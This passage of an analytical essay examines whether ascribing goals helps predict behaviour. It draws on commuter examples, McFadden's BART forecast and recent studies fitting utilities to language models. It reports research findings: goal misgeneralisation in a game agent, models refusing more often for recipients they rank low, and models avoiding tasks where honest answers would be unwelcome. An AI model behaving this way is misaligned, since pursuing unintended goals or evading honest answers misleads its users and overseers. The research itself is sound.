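1. To measure it from behaviour, a researcher must first choose a formal model, which lists the system's decisions and the outcomes it might care about.
2. The behaviour doesn't determine that choice, since the same moves can serve several goals.
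3. When several agents respond to one another, exact calculation becomes intractable, so the researcher has to add simplifying assumptions.
4. Looking inside the system doesn't remove the need to choose, because different mechanisms can pursue the same goal, and a goal depends partly on things outside the system.
5. Several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context.
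6. A score therefore describes how a system relates to a modelling framework, and not a property of the system alone.

The claim about mechanisms rests partly on an experiment in which Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks. They then gave the networks' raw weights to another program to identify which task each network had learned. Neither that program nor a more flexible version did better than chance. They infer that networks don't encode goals directly, though they concede that the programs they used may have been inadequate.

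That inference is weak. Two programs failed to read the tasks from the weights, but the weights and inputs together determine everything the networks do. Running each network on examples of both tasks would show more directly what it had learned. Their point about the outside world is stronger. A mouse may learn to look for cheese while representing only something yellow, and inspecting the mouse alone would not reveal that the yellow things around it are cheese.

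The rest of the argument is mostly sound, but its conclusion is less damaging than it may appear. A passenger walking forward through a train may be moving at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. His speed depends on what we compare him with, but both figures are facts. Similarly, both Martians can agree that ascribing a goal to Mrs Gardner's caller gains 5.85 bits over the Martian who can't see into his brain and loses 0.15 bits against the one who can.

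Xu and Rivera take the intentional stance to mean that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. Dennett himself wrote that people are free to adopt the stance or not, but that its success or failure is perfectly objective. He allowed that two interpretations of a person might predict her equally well and that nothing further would then decide between them, though it would still be a fact that they predicted equally well.

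For a figure to be a fact in this sense, whoever reports it has to fix the situations, the list of actions and outcomes, the goals considered, the score, and the baseline, including the information it gets and how long it can run. Two people who use the same settings and enough data should then get the same answer. Rajcic and Søgaard come close to accepting this. They don't consider the measures fundamentally misguided, and say they are open to using them as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings.

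Their objection still applies to anyone who reports a single number as "the" goal-directedness of a system. A researcher who chooses the settings after seeing the results can make the same thermostat look highly goal-directed or barely goal-directed. A forecaster has less freedom to do this, because the relevant baseline for him is the method he would otherwise have used.

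## Prediction when circumstances change

The main practical argument for ascribing goals to a person is that they still yield a forecast when her circumstances change. As long as her life goes on as before, a forecaster who knows her habits gains little by also asking what she wants. But if her road to work closes, or her city opens a railway, he has no record of a similar day to rely on. If he knows what she wants and what each new option would bring her, he can still work out which one she will take.

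### A commuter's road closes

Suppose a woman can drive to work by three routes. The bridge route is free and normally takes 25 minutes, the tunnel route costs £4 and takes 30, and the ring road is free and takes 60. She took the bridge on 199 of the last 200 mornings, even when roadworks slowed the drive to 40 minutes. On the other morning, an accident slowed the bridge route to 55 minutes, and she paid for the tunnel.

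A forecaster assumes that a commuter wants to get to work without wasting time or money, and that she knew about both delays. She paid £4 to save 25 minutes but refused to pay £4 to save 10, so the forecaster infers that a minute is worth between 16p and 40p to her.

Now the bridge closes for repairs. The tunnel saves 30 minutes over the ring road for £4, or about 13p a minute, so she should take the tunnel. Someone who ascribed no goal to her could also have guessed this, because she took the tunnel the last time the bridge was bad. The two methods diverge when the city adds a free bus that takes 38 minutes, an option that does not appear in her record. The tunnel would save her only 8 minutes over the bus, at 50p a minute, so the forecaster who ascribes a goal to her predicts that she will take the bus.

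The forecast depends on what the driver knows as well as on her goal. If nobody has told her about the closure, she will drive to the bridge as usual. The forecaster has also assumed that she cares only about time and money, which would be wrong if she hates buses.

### Forecasting a railway before it opened

The economist Daniel McFadden tested this kind of reasoning on a whole region in the 1970s, when San Francisco was building the Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) railway. McFadden (2002) recalls in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* that planners then relied on gravity models. These divide a city into zones and assume that traffic between two zones increases with their size and decreases with the travel time between them, much as gravity weakens with distance. Planners could use such a model to estimate the effect of widening a motorway, but it was of little use for predicting the effect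 of a new railway.

McFadden instead modelled each traveller as choosing the option with the highest utility, which depends on things like the walk to the stop and the wait. Because tastes differ, the model gives each option a probability. In the model's simplest form, this probability is proportional to exp(V), where V is the option's utility. This is the same formula as MEG's forecast for a single decision with β set to 1.

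Suppose surveys of people who drive or take the bus show that each minute of travel lowers utility by 0.05 and each pound by 0.25. A 40-minute car trip costing £5 then has a utility of −3.25, and a 60-minute bus trip costing £2 has a utility of −3.5, so 56% drive and 44% take the bus. A planned train that takes 45 minutes and costs £3 would have a utility of −3, and the formula predicts that 42% will take it, 33% will drive and 25% will take the bus. The planner can predict this before anyone has ridden the train because it differs from the car and the bus only in time and price, which people already trade off.

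McFadden's team surveyed travellers in 1972, carried out a larger survey in 1973, and interviewed the same people again in 1975, when BART was running.

| How people travelled to work | Forecast | Actual | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| By BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | +0.1 |
| By bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | +2.7 |
| In a shared car | 22.9% | 21.7% | +1.2 |
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | −4.1 |

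The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden says it rested loosely on gravity models "with a dollop of BART boosterism". If we score only whether each trip was by BART, McFadden's forecast was better than the official one by about 0.054 bits per trip, or 54 bits over a thousand trips. A forecaster who relied on the record alone, and so gave BART zero probability, would have scored minus infinity after a single BART trip.

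This success was partly due to luck. The forecasts for the other three kinds of travel were wrong by an average of 2.7 percentage points. An error of that size for BART would have meant a forecast of 3.5% or 8.9%, still much better than the official figure but far less impressive than the team's 6.3%. McFadden wrote that the team was partly "right for the wrong reasons". It had overestimated how far people would walk to public transport, and so underestimated how much access to stations by car or bus mattered.

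The formula can also be badly wrong about a new option, even when the utilities are right. Suppose the city adds a second bus, identical to the first except for its colour, instead of the train. The formula predicts that the share of travellers who drive will fall from 56% to 39%, although nobody who preferred driving has any new reason to take a bus. This happens because it treats the tastes the planner doesn't know about as separate for each option, when someone who dislikes one bus will dislike the other. Planners therefore have to decide which options resemble each other, which they can't work out from the traveller's goal alone.

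Another difficulty is that, according to McFadden, people's perceptions are especially sensitive to context when they choose between unfamiliar options. He thinks forecasts that assume self-interest are often roughly right because people learn rules that keep them from acting plainly against their own interests. But people learn these rules from experience, which they don't have with a new option. Forecasters therefore most need to reason from goals in the situations where people are most likely to misjudge what serves them.

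### Lotteries in 44 groups of people

BART was a single test, and the rival forecast was poor. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test comparing economic models with machine learning. They collected data from 14 papers on experiments in which people stated the certain sum they considered as good as a given lottery. The data covered 44 groups of people, with an average of about 2,750 answers per group.

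Two of the methods they compared use a utility function. Expected utility theory, in the version they used, has one adjustable number, for how much someone dislikes risk. Prospect theory also allows people to distort probabilities, by replacing a probability p with

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

If δ is 1 and γ is 0.5, for example, people treat a 10% chance as 25% and a 90% chance as 75%. The other two methods were general-purpose learning algorithms with no built-in knowledge of lotteries. One, a random forest, averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree uses yes-or-no questions to sort the lotteries into groups and makes the same prediction for every lottery in a group.

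When the researchers fitted each method to some of a group's answers and tested it on the rest, both algorithms beat both theories in 38 of the 44 groups. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility theory's was 1.21 times. The researchers then fitted the methods to one group and tested them on another. An earlier version of the study, *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022), divided each error by the smallest error that any of the methods achieved when fitted to the new group itself. The middle 90% of these ratios ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest, so the random forest did much worse in its bad cases.

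To find out why, Andrews and colleagues separated the effect of new people from the effect of new lotteries. One of the 14 papers covered people in 30 countries, who all faced nearly identical lotteries.

| What is new in the test | Which methods predicted better |
|---|---|
| Neither the group nor the kind of lottery | The algorithms, slightly |
| The people | About equal |
| The people and often the lotteries | The theories |
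| The lottery | The theories, by the widest margin |

So the theories had no advantage in predicting strangers' answers, but they did have an advantage in predicting answers to questions that were not in the data, as we would expect if the claim for goals is right.

The 2022 version uses an invented example to show how this happens. Someone values a 50% chance of $10 at $3. A utility function can fit this answer exactly, and so can a decision tree that predicts $3 for everything. The next lottery has a 10% chance of paying $20 and otherwise pays $10. The utility function implies a value just under $11, but the tree still predicts $3, even though the lottery pays at least $10.

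The last row of the table exaggerates the advantage for a similar reason. In the main version of that test, the researchers fitted each method to answers about a single lottery, and a random forest can learn only one number from those answers. The theories still did better when the methods had three or five lotteries to learn from. The gap also narrowed in the comparison between groups when the methods learned from three groups instead of one, so an algorithm with enough varied data might close it.

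It is also uncertain how much ascribing goals contributed to the theories' better predictions. Andrews and colleagues conclude that the theories do better because they relate people's answers across lotteries, not because the algorithms are more flexible. But a rule of thumb such as "nine-tenths of the average payout" would also relate those answers, without ascribing a utility function to anyone. The study compared the theories with algorithms that learn from scratch, but not with the best mechanical rule that someone who understood lotteries could write. Wu, who co-wrote the study, calls the result "suggestive evidence" that the algorithms' superiority on familiar data does not reliably carry over, in the dissertation *Computational Methods in Economics* (2026).

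### Flexible models on familiar tasks

Machine learning's advantage on familiar data is well established. Liang (2025) writes in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* that learning algorithms now outperform classic economic models at predicting the results of bargaining, choices under uncertainty, and people's future jobs and wages. Andrews and colleagues cite Plonsky and colleagues (2019), who found that machine learning predicts better than economic models, and Peterson and colleagues (2021), who used it to find regularities in people's choices that existing models had missed. Plonsky and colleagues also fed ideas from economic theory into their algorithms. Such hybrids might combine the algorithms' accuracy with the theories' ability to predict in new circumstances, but Andrews and colleagues left that test to others.

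*Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour* (Aguiar, 2026) uses data from an existing experiment in which 1,000 American adults completed 26 lists of paired options. On each list, one option becomes steadily more attractive from row to row, and the person marks the row where she switches to it. The lists cover eight kinds of choice, such as risk, delay, losses and sharing money with others. Aguiar hid all of a person's answers of one kind and predicted them from her other answers, using a model that Google had trained on artificial tables of data.

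The model came within two rows of the right answer 71% of the time, compared with 40% for guessing the typical person's answer. When Aguiar shuffled the visible answers between people, the model's advantage disappeared, so it had been using each person's visible answers to predict her other answers.

He then replaced the last stage of the model with a single utility rule for all 26 lists, and accuracy fell only to 66%. When he fitted the rule without any answers of the kind he was predicting, accuracy was still 63%. This looks like strong evidence that one utility function carries over from one kind of choice to another, such as from choices about risk to choices about delay.

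But the utility rule assigns the highest utility to the answer that a formula predicts, much as the trivial utility function assigns the highest utility to whatever a system does. The formula turns the model's internal state into an ideal switching row, and the utility of every other row falls with its distance from the ideal. The rule could still have failed, because the same formula has to work for every kind of choice. Its success shows that the model stores its predictions in a common format, but is weaker evidence about whether people want the same things when they gamble and when they wait. Aguiar treats applying utilities directly to lotteries, dates and payments as a further step.

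The hidden choices were also not new in the way BART was. For every list, the model received 100 other people's answers as well, whereas McFadden could not ask anyone who had commuted by BART.

### When several goals fit the past

A forecaster can use a goal to predict what someone will do in a new situation only if it is the right goal, and past behaviour may fit many goals. If the commuter had never met a delay, her record would show only that she takes the quickest route when no other route is cheaper. Any value of her time, from zero up, would fit that record, and another thousand mornings on the bridge without a delay would not narrow the range. The two delays she did meet narrowed it to between 16p and 40p a minute.

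How much that range improves prediction depends on the new circumstances. With a 38-minute bus, the range was enough to predict whether the traveller would choose the bus or the tunnel, a full bit better than a random guess. If the bus takes 45 minutes, the tunnel costs about 27p for each minute it saves, which is inside the range. A forecaster who considers every value in the range equally likely then gives the tunnel a probability of 56%, and on average gains less than a hundredth of a bit over a random guess.

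A forecaster may be unsure which results she is pursuing, as well as how much weight she gives each one. Suppose she drops her son at a nursery next to her office. On every working day, "she drives to the office" and "she drives to the nursery" predict the same trip. If her firm moves across town, a forecaster who chose the office as her goal expects her to go straight there, while one who chose the nursery expects her to cross the bridge first. MEG gives both goals the same score because it averages only over the situations she has met. Trained AI agents sometimes pursue the wrong goal because two results coincided in this way throughout their training.

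### Goals and errors of reasoning

All this assumes she pursues her goals sensibly. If she may make systematic mistakes, the forecaster has to ascribe a goal and a systematic error together, and a change in one can offset a change in the other. Suppose someone always values a 10% chance of a prize at a quarter of the prize, and nobody has asked her about any other probability.

| What the forecaster ascribes to her | Value of a 10% chance of £100 | Value of a 90% chance of £100 |
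|---|---|---|
| Utility in proportion to money, and distorted probabilities (γ = 0.5) | £25 | £75 |
| Utility equal to money to the power 1.66, and correct probabilities | £25 | £94 |

The two accounts make the same predictions for a 10% chance of any prize, so however many questions of that kind we ask her, the answers cannot distinguish between them. Their predictions differ by £19 for a 90% chance.

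Simplicity does not decide between the two accounts, because each adds one adjustable number to the standard theory. Andrews and colleagues rule out the second account in advance by considering only utility functions in which extra money never matters more as the sums grow, a common restriction in economics. It may well be right, but they did not derive it from the data. Such trade-offs support Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that nobody can infer a system's goals from its behaviour alone.

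Some pairs of accounts predict the same behavior in every situation. A mouse that wants cheese and always makes the best move behaves exactly like a mouse that hates cheese and always makes the worst one. A program for the second mouse is hardly longer than a program for the first, since it only needs to pick the lowest utility instead of the highest. A forecaster who expects the mouse not to change can use either account.

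The choice between the two accounts matters when someone corrects the error. If a teacher convinces the woman in the table that a 10% chance really is one in ten, the account with distorted probabilities predicts that her valuation will drop from £25 to £10. The account with correct probabilities predicts no change, because on that account she was never mistaken. Getting better information is one of the most common ways people's circumstances change, and a forecaster who has mistaken an error for a goal will expect the information to have no effect.

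He can protect himself by gathering separate evidence about her beliefs, for example by asking her how often a one-in-ten chance succeeds. He can also look for situations where the rival accounts lead to different predictions, as Bennett did when he wondered how his fly-catching animal would treat a motionless piece of bark.

### Would it act differently?

Everything so far assumes that the person will adjust to her new circumstances. In *Discovering Agents* (2023), Kenton and colleagues propose defining an agent by this kind of adjustment, as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. The commuter qualifies because she would stop crossing the bridge if it no longer led to work.

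Testing this requires intervening as well as observing. The tester has to distinguish ordinary events, such as which way a mouse moves this time and whether it gets the cheese, from the mechanisms behind them. These mechanisms include the mouse's policy and the way its moves determine whether it gets the cheese. The tester changes how moves lead to cheese and checks whether the policy changes in response. For instance, the tester could put the mouse in a cart with two levers and reverse the steering, so that the left lever now takes it right. The mouse passes if it starts pressing the right lever when the cheese is on the left.

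The mouse needs a chance to discover the change, or it will fail for lack of information. The tester also has to compare policies, not just actions, because almost anything acts differently when its surroundings change.

The thermostat shows why. Suppose someone replaces the heater with a cooler, so that "on" now makes the room colder. The thermostat is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 18, so it turns the cooler on and leaves it on all day. Its actions have changed, since it used to switch off every so often, but it fails the test because its policy is still "on when cold".

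Before the cooler was attached, the goal "it keeps the room near 20" and the rule "it switches on when the room is cold" predicted the same things, so ascribing the goal gained nothing. With the cooler attached, they disagree, and the goal gives the wrong prediction. Ascribing the goal to this device was therefore worse than unnecessary, because it would have misled anyone who relied on it in the one situation where its prediction differed from the rule's.

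A different thermostat could pass if, whenever the room was too cold, it tried each setting for five minutes and kept the one that brought the temperature closer to 20. With a cooler attached, it would soon leave the power off. Someone who ascribed to it the goal of keeping the room comfortable would predict this, even though nobody had ever seen it leave the power off in a cold room.

The result also depends on when the tester makes the change. If, before the ordinary thermostat was built, the tester had told the manufacturer that it would control a cooler, the manufacturer would have reversed the switch, giving the device a different policy. The manufacturer and the thermostat together therefore pass the test, though the installed thermostat alone fails it. The same holds for an animal that cannot learn but whose species evolves. A forecaster should choose the version of the test that matches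 his question. He can predict next winter's models from what the manufacturer wants, but he should predict the thermostat already on his wall from its rule.

MacDermott and colleagues point out two limits of the approach. Somebody has to label each variable by hand as a mechanism or an ordinary event, and the answer is only yes or no. Forecasters usually need more detail. The Roomba with a sensor that stops its wheels in the air adapts to being lifted but would keep spreading black paint, so a yes from one experiment is little help in predicting how it will respond to another.

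The required changes are easy to make in a simulation but often impossible elsewhere. For example, nobody can reverse the effect of a firm's prices to see how the firm responds. Where the change can't be made, a forecaster has to wait for circumstances to change, as happened when BART opened, and record a prediction beforehand.

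## Goals ascribed to trained AI systems

Testing a language model in new circumstances is much easier than testing a firm, because anyone can type a different prompt. Researchers can restart the same model thousands of times, vary one detail, and compare its behavior with a forecast they wrote down beforehand.

Several features of trained AI systems favour ascribing goals to them. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible 200-token replies to a single prompt, and nobody has a short mechanical account of how it picks one. Its developer does have a complete account in the network's billions of parameters, and can run a copy to find the probability of every next token. But the copy needs the exact prompt, which someone trying to predict the model's behaviour next month doesn't have. A goal that held across prompts would be very useful to that person.

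A trained model may not have any goal that holds across prompts. A traveller who hates waiting at airports on Monday will still hate it on Tuesday, but a model that has learned from the writing of millions of people can argue for one position and then, in a new conversation, for the opposite one.

### Goals beyond the text

Some goals are useless for predicting a language model. The goal "to write this reply" fits any model once it has written the reply, which is why MacDermott and colleagues saw little point in scoring a model on its own text. The goal "to write the most probable continuation" doesn't help either, because it means the continuation that is most probable according to the model, and a forecaster has to run the model to find out which continuation that is.

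A goal can improve the forecast only if it concerns something the text might bring about, such as a user giving money to one charity instead of another, a program passing its tests, or a player finishing a game richer than her partner. The experiments below all use outcomes of this kind.

### The coin at the end of the level

Video game experiments in 2022 gave an early demonstration of how predictions based on a system's intended goal can fail. Researchers trained an agent to reach a coin at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the end of the level. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system remains competent in new circumstances but brings about an outcome its trainers did not intend.

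During training, "it wants the coin" and "it wants to reach the end" led to the same predictions, so a forecaster who began with even odds between them would still have had even odds after a million levels. Suppose that, once the coin has moved, the forecaster expects the agent to reach the destination matching its goal with probability 0.95. A single level in which the agent goes to the end then shifts the odds to 19 to 1 in favour of that goal. A forecaster who had assumed the agent wanted the coin scores log₂ 0.05 = −4.32 bits on that level, 3.32 bits worse than one who gave each destination a probability of 0.5.

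The agent's behaviour also fits the rule "keep moving in the same direction and get past any obstacle", which specifies no outcome. Distinguishing this rule from the goal of reaching the end of the level would require placing the end behind the agent's starting point.

### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Language models can answer questions about what they would choose, so researchers can infer preferences from their answers, much as economists infer shoppers' preferences from purchases. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed 23 models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, which included "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The prompt asked which state of the world the model would prefer and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers into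 a probability that the model would prefer one outcome to the other.

They then gave every outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and fitted these numbers to the answers with the formula

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility of 1 and y of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

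This utility function can fail to fit, unlike the trivial one, because an outcome's utility has to be the same whatever it is paired with. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so an arbitrary list of answers takes 124,750 bits to record, while a ranking of the outcomes takes about 3,770 bits. A model whose answers follow a ranking is therefore far more predictable than one that answers at random.

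Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced them less than 1% of the time. Larger models were also more decisive. The researchers concluded that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense" and are more than biases repeated from the training data.

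Later work raises several problems with this conclusion. Averaging over both orders can hide a simple habit, such as always answering "A". A model with that habit would choose each outcome half the time, so its fitted utilities would all be equal and useless for prediction, even though the habit would predict every answer. Real models fall somewhere in between. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that models choosing between investment portfolios rarely had cyclic preferences, but often gave different weights to identical portfolios when the label or position changed. Predicting a particular answer therefore requires knowing the order of the options as well as the utilities.

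Forcing models to choose may create some of the preferences they appear to have. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared what 24 models endorsed in the abstract with what they chose in concrete scenarios. Allowing neutral answers to the abstract questions filtered out weak preferences, and the remaining ranking correlated much better with the models' forced choices in the scenarios. But when the scenarios also allowed neutral answers, many models consistently answered "Depends" or "Equal Preference", and the correlation fell to around zero or below. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites an earlier study in which the apparent consistency of models' values depended strongly on how the researchers elicited them.

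A model's choice can also reflect what it treats as likely rather than what it treats as good. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues separate the two by asking the model for its probabilities as well as its decision, then working out how bad each kind of error would have to be for that decision to be the best one. Suppose a model puts the chance of an illness at 20% and recommends treatment. If it is minimising expected loss, it must count a missed illness as at least four times as bad as a needless treatment. That figure can then be used to predict its recommendation for another patient, even one with a quite different chance of illness.

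### From choices to advice and work

A utility function that predicts more answers of the same kind is a modest achievement. A person who wants pandas to survive will say so in a survey, but she may also give money, recommend a charity and work late for it. If a model's preferences resemble hers, they should also affect what it does in situations very different from a survey.

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute measured five leading models' preferences among 72 possible donation recipients. They asked each model which recipient it preferred in each of the 2,556 possible pairs, five times per pair, and separately asked it to rank 36 of the recipients directly. In every model, the ranking derived from the pairs and the direct ranking had a correlation of at least 0.91, where 1 would mean an identical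 order.

In fresh conversations, the researchers then asked the models which recipient a user should give to. The advice closely followed the preferences, with correlations from 0.94 to 0.98. When the user had $100,000 to divide, the correlations were between 0.80 and 0.91. Models often refuse such questions, so the researchers made each reply open with a statement of compliance and retried up to 100 times. Without the prepared opening, all five models refused more often when the question involved recipients they ranked low.

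Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences hardly affected their performance. They set the models reading questions and told them that correct answers would let the user donate prize money to a named recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse and two showed no clear difference. In the model with the strongest link between preference and accuracy, accuracy rose from 88.9% for its least preferred recipients to 89.5% for its favourites. If half of the 9,427 questions came with a favourite and half with a least favourite, knowing which was which would reduce a forecaster's total log loss in predicting which answers were correct by less than one bit. On harder tasks that required tools and several steps, the researchers found no significant effect in any model, though they ran too few trials to detect a small one.

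Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran a more direct test. They fitted utilities to seven models' choices between outcomes such as saving a number of people from a named country or a number of giant pandas. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. The researchers told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the entries in pairs without seeing this promise.

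Across 8,400 pairs, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time excluding ties, which is indistinguishable from chance. The judges could detect better work, since entries written with an added exhortation about the importance of doing well won 76.8% of the time. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" also improved the work, and promising money to a harmful cause made it worse than promising nothing.

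The table shows these results as bits gained over a random guess, assuming the forecaster knows his accuracy and states it as his probability.

| What the forecaster knows | What he predicts | How often he is right | Bits gained per forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted utilities | Which outcome the model chooses | 94.4% | 0.69 |
| Which prompt urged the model to do well | Which entry wins | 76.8% | 0.22 |
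| Which prompt called it "world-class" | Which entry wins | 61.2% | 0.04 |
| Which prompt promised to fund harm | Which entry loses | 59.5% | 0.03 |
| Fitted utilities | Which entry wins | 51.2% | 0.0004 |

Even a strong preference would have no effect if the models did not take the promise seriously, but a promise in much the same form did change their work when the cause was harmful. The stakes were not too low either, since offering to save 1,000 lives did no more than offering nothing. The test still has limits, because Zhou and Ackerman could not afford to include the most advanced models, and a preference might affect something other than the quality of writing.

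Both studies' results fit the simple rule that a model names the option it rates higher whenever it is asked to compare options. This rule accounts for the survey answers and donation advice without ascribing to the model a goal of helping the recipient. Bennett's unity condition would require more varied behaviour, such as a model giving favourable advice, refusing, working harder and looking for new opportunities, all in ways that help the same recipient. The refusals are only weak evidence of such variety. On the reading questions in Slama and colleagues' study, one model refused more often for recipients it ranked low, another refused more often for those it ranked high, a third showed no clear pattern, and two never refused.

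In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) linked choices more closely to actions by making 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models avoided tedious work and questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. They also preferred tasks whose ideal answers resembled what they wrote when left to write freely, which the researchers call "leisure". These preferences were stronger and more coherent in more capable models. A forecaster can use them to predict which task a model will pick, which helps when assigning work, but could also describe them as dispositions towards kinds of task without supposing that the model is trying to achieve anything.

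### Playing games with a partner

The most recent test found that preferences can carry over from one situation to another if the forecaster infers them from the right kind of behaviour. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had three models of about 30 billion parameters play three games in which private gain can conflict with the common good. They also gave the models fifteen tests of the kind economists and psychologists use to measure generosity and concern for the environment.

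In one game, each player receives ten tokens of play money per round and decides how many to contribute. Suppose each token contributed returns 0.6 to the contributor and gives 0.8 to the partner. A player who cares only about her own money should contribute nothing, because she would lose 0.4 on each token. A player who values both players' money equally should contribute all ten, because each token contributed yields 1.4 in total.

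In the fifteen tests, all three models weighed their own and their partner's money about equally. In the games, they gave their partner's money close to zero weight. A forecaster who relied on the tests would therefore overestimate the models' generosity in the games. Poor planning can't fully explain the difference, because even in the last round, when there was nothing left to plan for, the models earned more for themselves than predicted from the tests.

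Abels and colleagues forecast a model's moves by combining a utility function with several ways the model might fall short of maximizing it. The model may choose imprecisely, with a rationality parameter like MEG's, or discount the future, look only one step ahead, repeat its last move, or sometimes move at random. They fitted the utility function and these departures from it to one game, then forecast moves in another without refitting. They compared these forecasts with baseline forecasts that assumed the model would perfectly follow the instructions it had received about its values. The transferred forecasts named the right move at least as often as the baseline in most comparisons and had a better logarithmic score in all of them.

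That is the best evidence so far that ascribing preferences to a language model can help predict its behavior in a situation where nobody has yet observed it. But part of the advantage in the logarithmic score arose because the other forecaster was almost certain of every move and was penalized heavily for each mistake. The transferred account also included the model's habits, and the comparison doesn't show how much these and the preferences each contributed. The researchers didn't test the transfer against a good mechanical rule. The partners followed fixed rules that the prompt disclosed, and each game had only one wording, so it's unclear how far the result would extend to an unpredictable partner or a differently worded game.

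### The goal the user sets

Most people who use an AI agent ascribe to it the simpler goal of doing the task they gave it. This works very well for many purposes. Someone who asks for a translation into French can be confident of getting French, even though the vast majority of possible replies are not in French.

Everitt and colleagues compare a system's performance with the best its abilities allow. They applied this measure to models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four tasks that combine several abilities. For example, a model might succeed 90% of the time at each of three steps when it does them separately. If it used those abilities fully, it would complete all three about 73% of the time. If it completes them only 55% of the time, and a random agent never does, it scores 0.55/0.73, or about 0.75. Most of the models scored below 1.

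With such a shortfall, a forecaster who relies on the agent's assigned goal and a list of its abilities will overestimate what it achieves. The forecaster can correct for a steady shortfall, but this is harder if the agent gets distracted. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes tests that changed an agent's surroundings in several ways. The agent coped with intermediate goals and with changes that left the task equally difficult, but features that looked like goals and had nothing to do with its task did affect it. Someone who knew only the agent's instructions would not have expected this effect.

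### Roles, instructions and imitation

A model that appears to pursue a goal may instead be playing a character, following instructions in the prompt, or reproducing what people tend to write. These explanations predict different behavior when the prompt changes.

| Assumption about the model | What should change its behaviour | What should not |
|---|---|---|
| It has a stable goal | A change in what its actions bring about | A new character with the same options |
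| It plays a role | A new character | A fresh conversation with the same character |
| It follows instructions | A new request | A reward that the request doesn't mention caring about |
| It imitates text | Signs of what people usually say or do | A difference in results that people's writing ignores |

The character a model is told to play clearly affects its behavior. Abels and colleagues wrote instructions for 24 characters with different priorities. On a scale from 0 (caring only about one's own money) to 1 (caring only about the partner's), models told to be wholly selfish scored 0.05 in the games, and those told to be wholly generous scored 0.93. Slama and colleagues cite a study that found instead that models' values stayed stable under a variety of characters. Both findings can be right, because an explicit order to value only the partner's money leaves less room for a model's usual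 tendencies than a description of someone's background does.

A forecaster who accepts the role-playing account can still ascribe goals to the character, and his forecast will be good for as long as the model stays in character. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) suggests how this might work inside a network. The study fitted utilities to two models' choices between tasks and trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the network's internal activity, to predict them. A probe trained on a model's ordinary assistant character also predicted other characters' preferences from the network's activity while it played them. The network may therefore store different characters' preferences in a common format, much as Aguiar's model did for different kinds of choice.

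In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein divide the question of whether a chatbot has beliefs, desires and intentions into two parts, one about its internal representations and one about its dispositions to act. They argue that language models meet key conditions set by several philosophical theories of representation. A chatbot could meet all of these conditions and still be hard to predict from its desires if its dispositions to act depend on which character the last prompt led it to adopt.

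Instruction-following explains why an exhortation improved the writing in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment while a promised reward did not. It explains less well why the promise of funding for a harmful cause made the writing worse, since nobody had asked for worse work. It also does not fully explain the models' moves in the games. If models only followed their instructions, with some mistakes, the priorities in those instructions should predict their moves as well as any others. Abels and colleagues found that priorities fitted to a model's earlier choices predicted its new choices better than the instructed priorities did, even after allowing for mistakes. For example, characters told to care only about the environment gave it a weight of 0.99 in a game about avoiding a collective loss but 0.42 in a game about sharing a limited resource.

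Imitation is the hardest of the three to rule out. Mazeika and colleagues contrast a coherent value system with repeating scattered opinions, which would presumably produce more preference cycles. But people's writing also contains fairly consistent rankings. Most people would rather save a thousand lives than receive a pet, so a model that imitated them well would choose consistently too. Imitation could also explain the "leisure" that Wang and colleagues found, since a model that tends to produce certain text may tend to choose tasks that call for it. The researchers say only that training objectives don't explain this preference.

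A tester can check whether a model is imitating people or acting on a preference by showing it a human pattern that gives it no reason to change its choices. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) did this with two invented currencies, Tanas and Tenits, which exchange at one to one. The researchers told ChatGPT and Qwen that people treat the currencies differently, and gave examples such as people preferring 28 Tanas to 26 Tenits. That example is no reason to favour Tanas, since 28 of either currency is worth more than 26 of the other. A system that wanted money should be indifferent between equal sums in the two currencies, whereas one that copies patterns in its prompt might start to favour Tanas.

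### Shah's comment

Even if these experiments had all favoured ascribing goals, they would leave open whether the systems are dangerous, which is what worries AI safety researchers. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* treats an agent as anything that can be reliably predicted with the intentional stance. In the comments on the essay, Rohin Shah mostly agreed that this is what people mean by an agent, but thought that it could not support arguments that AI is dangerous.

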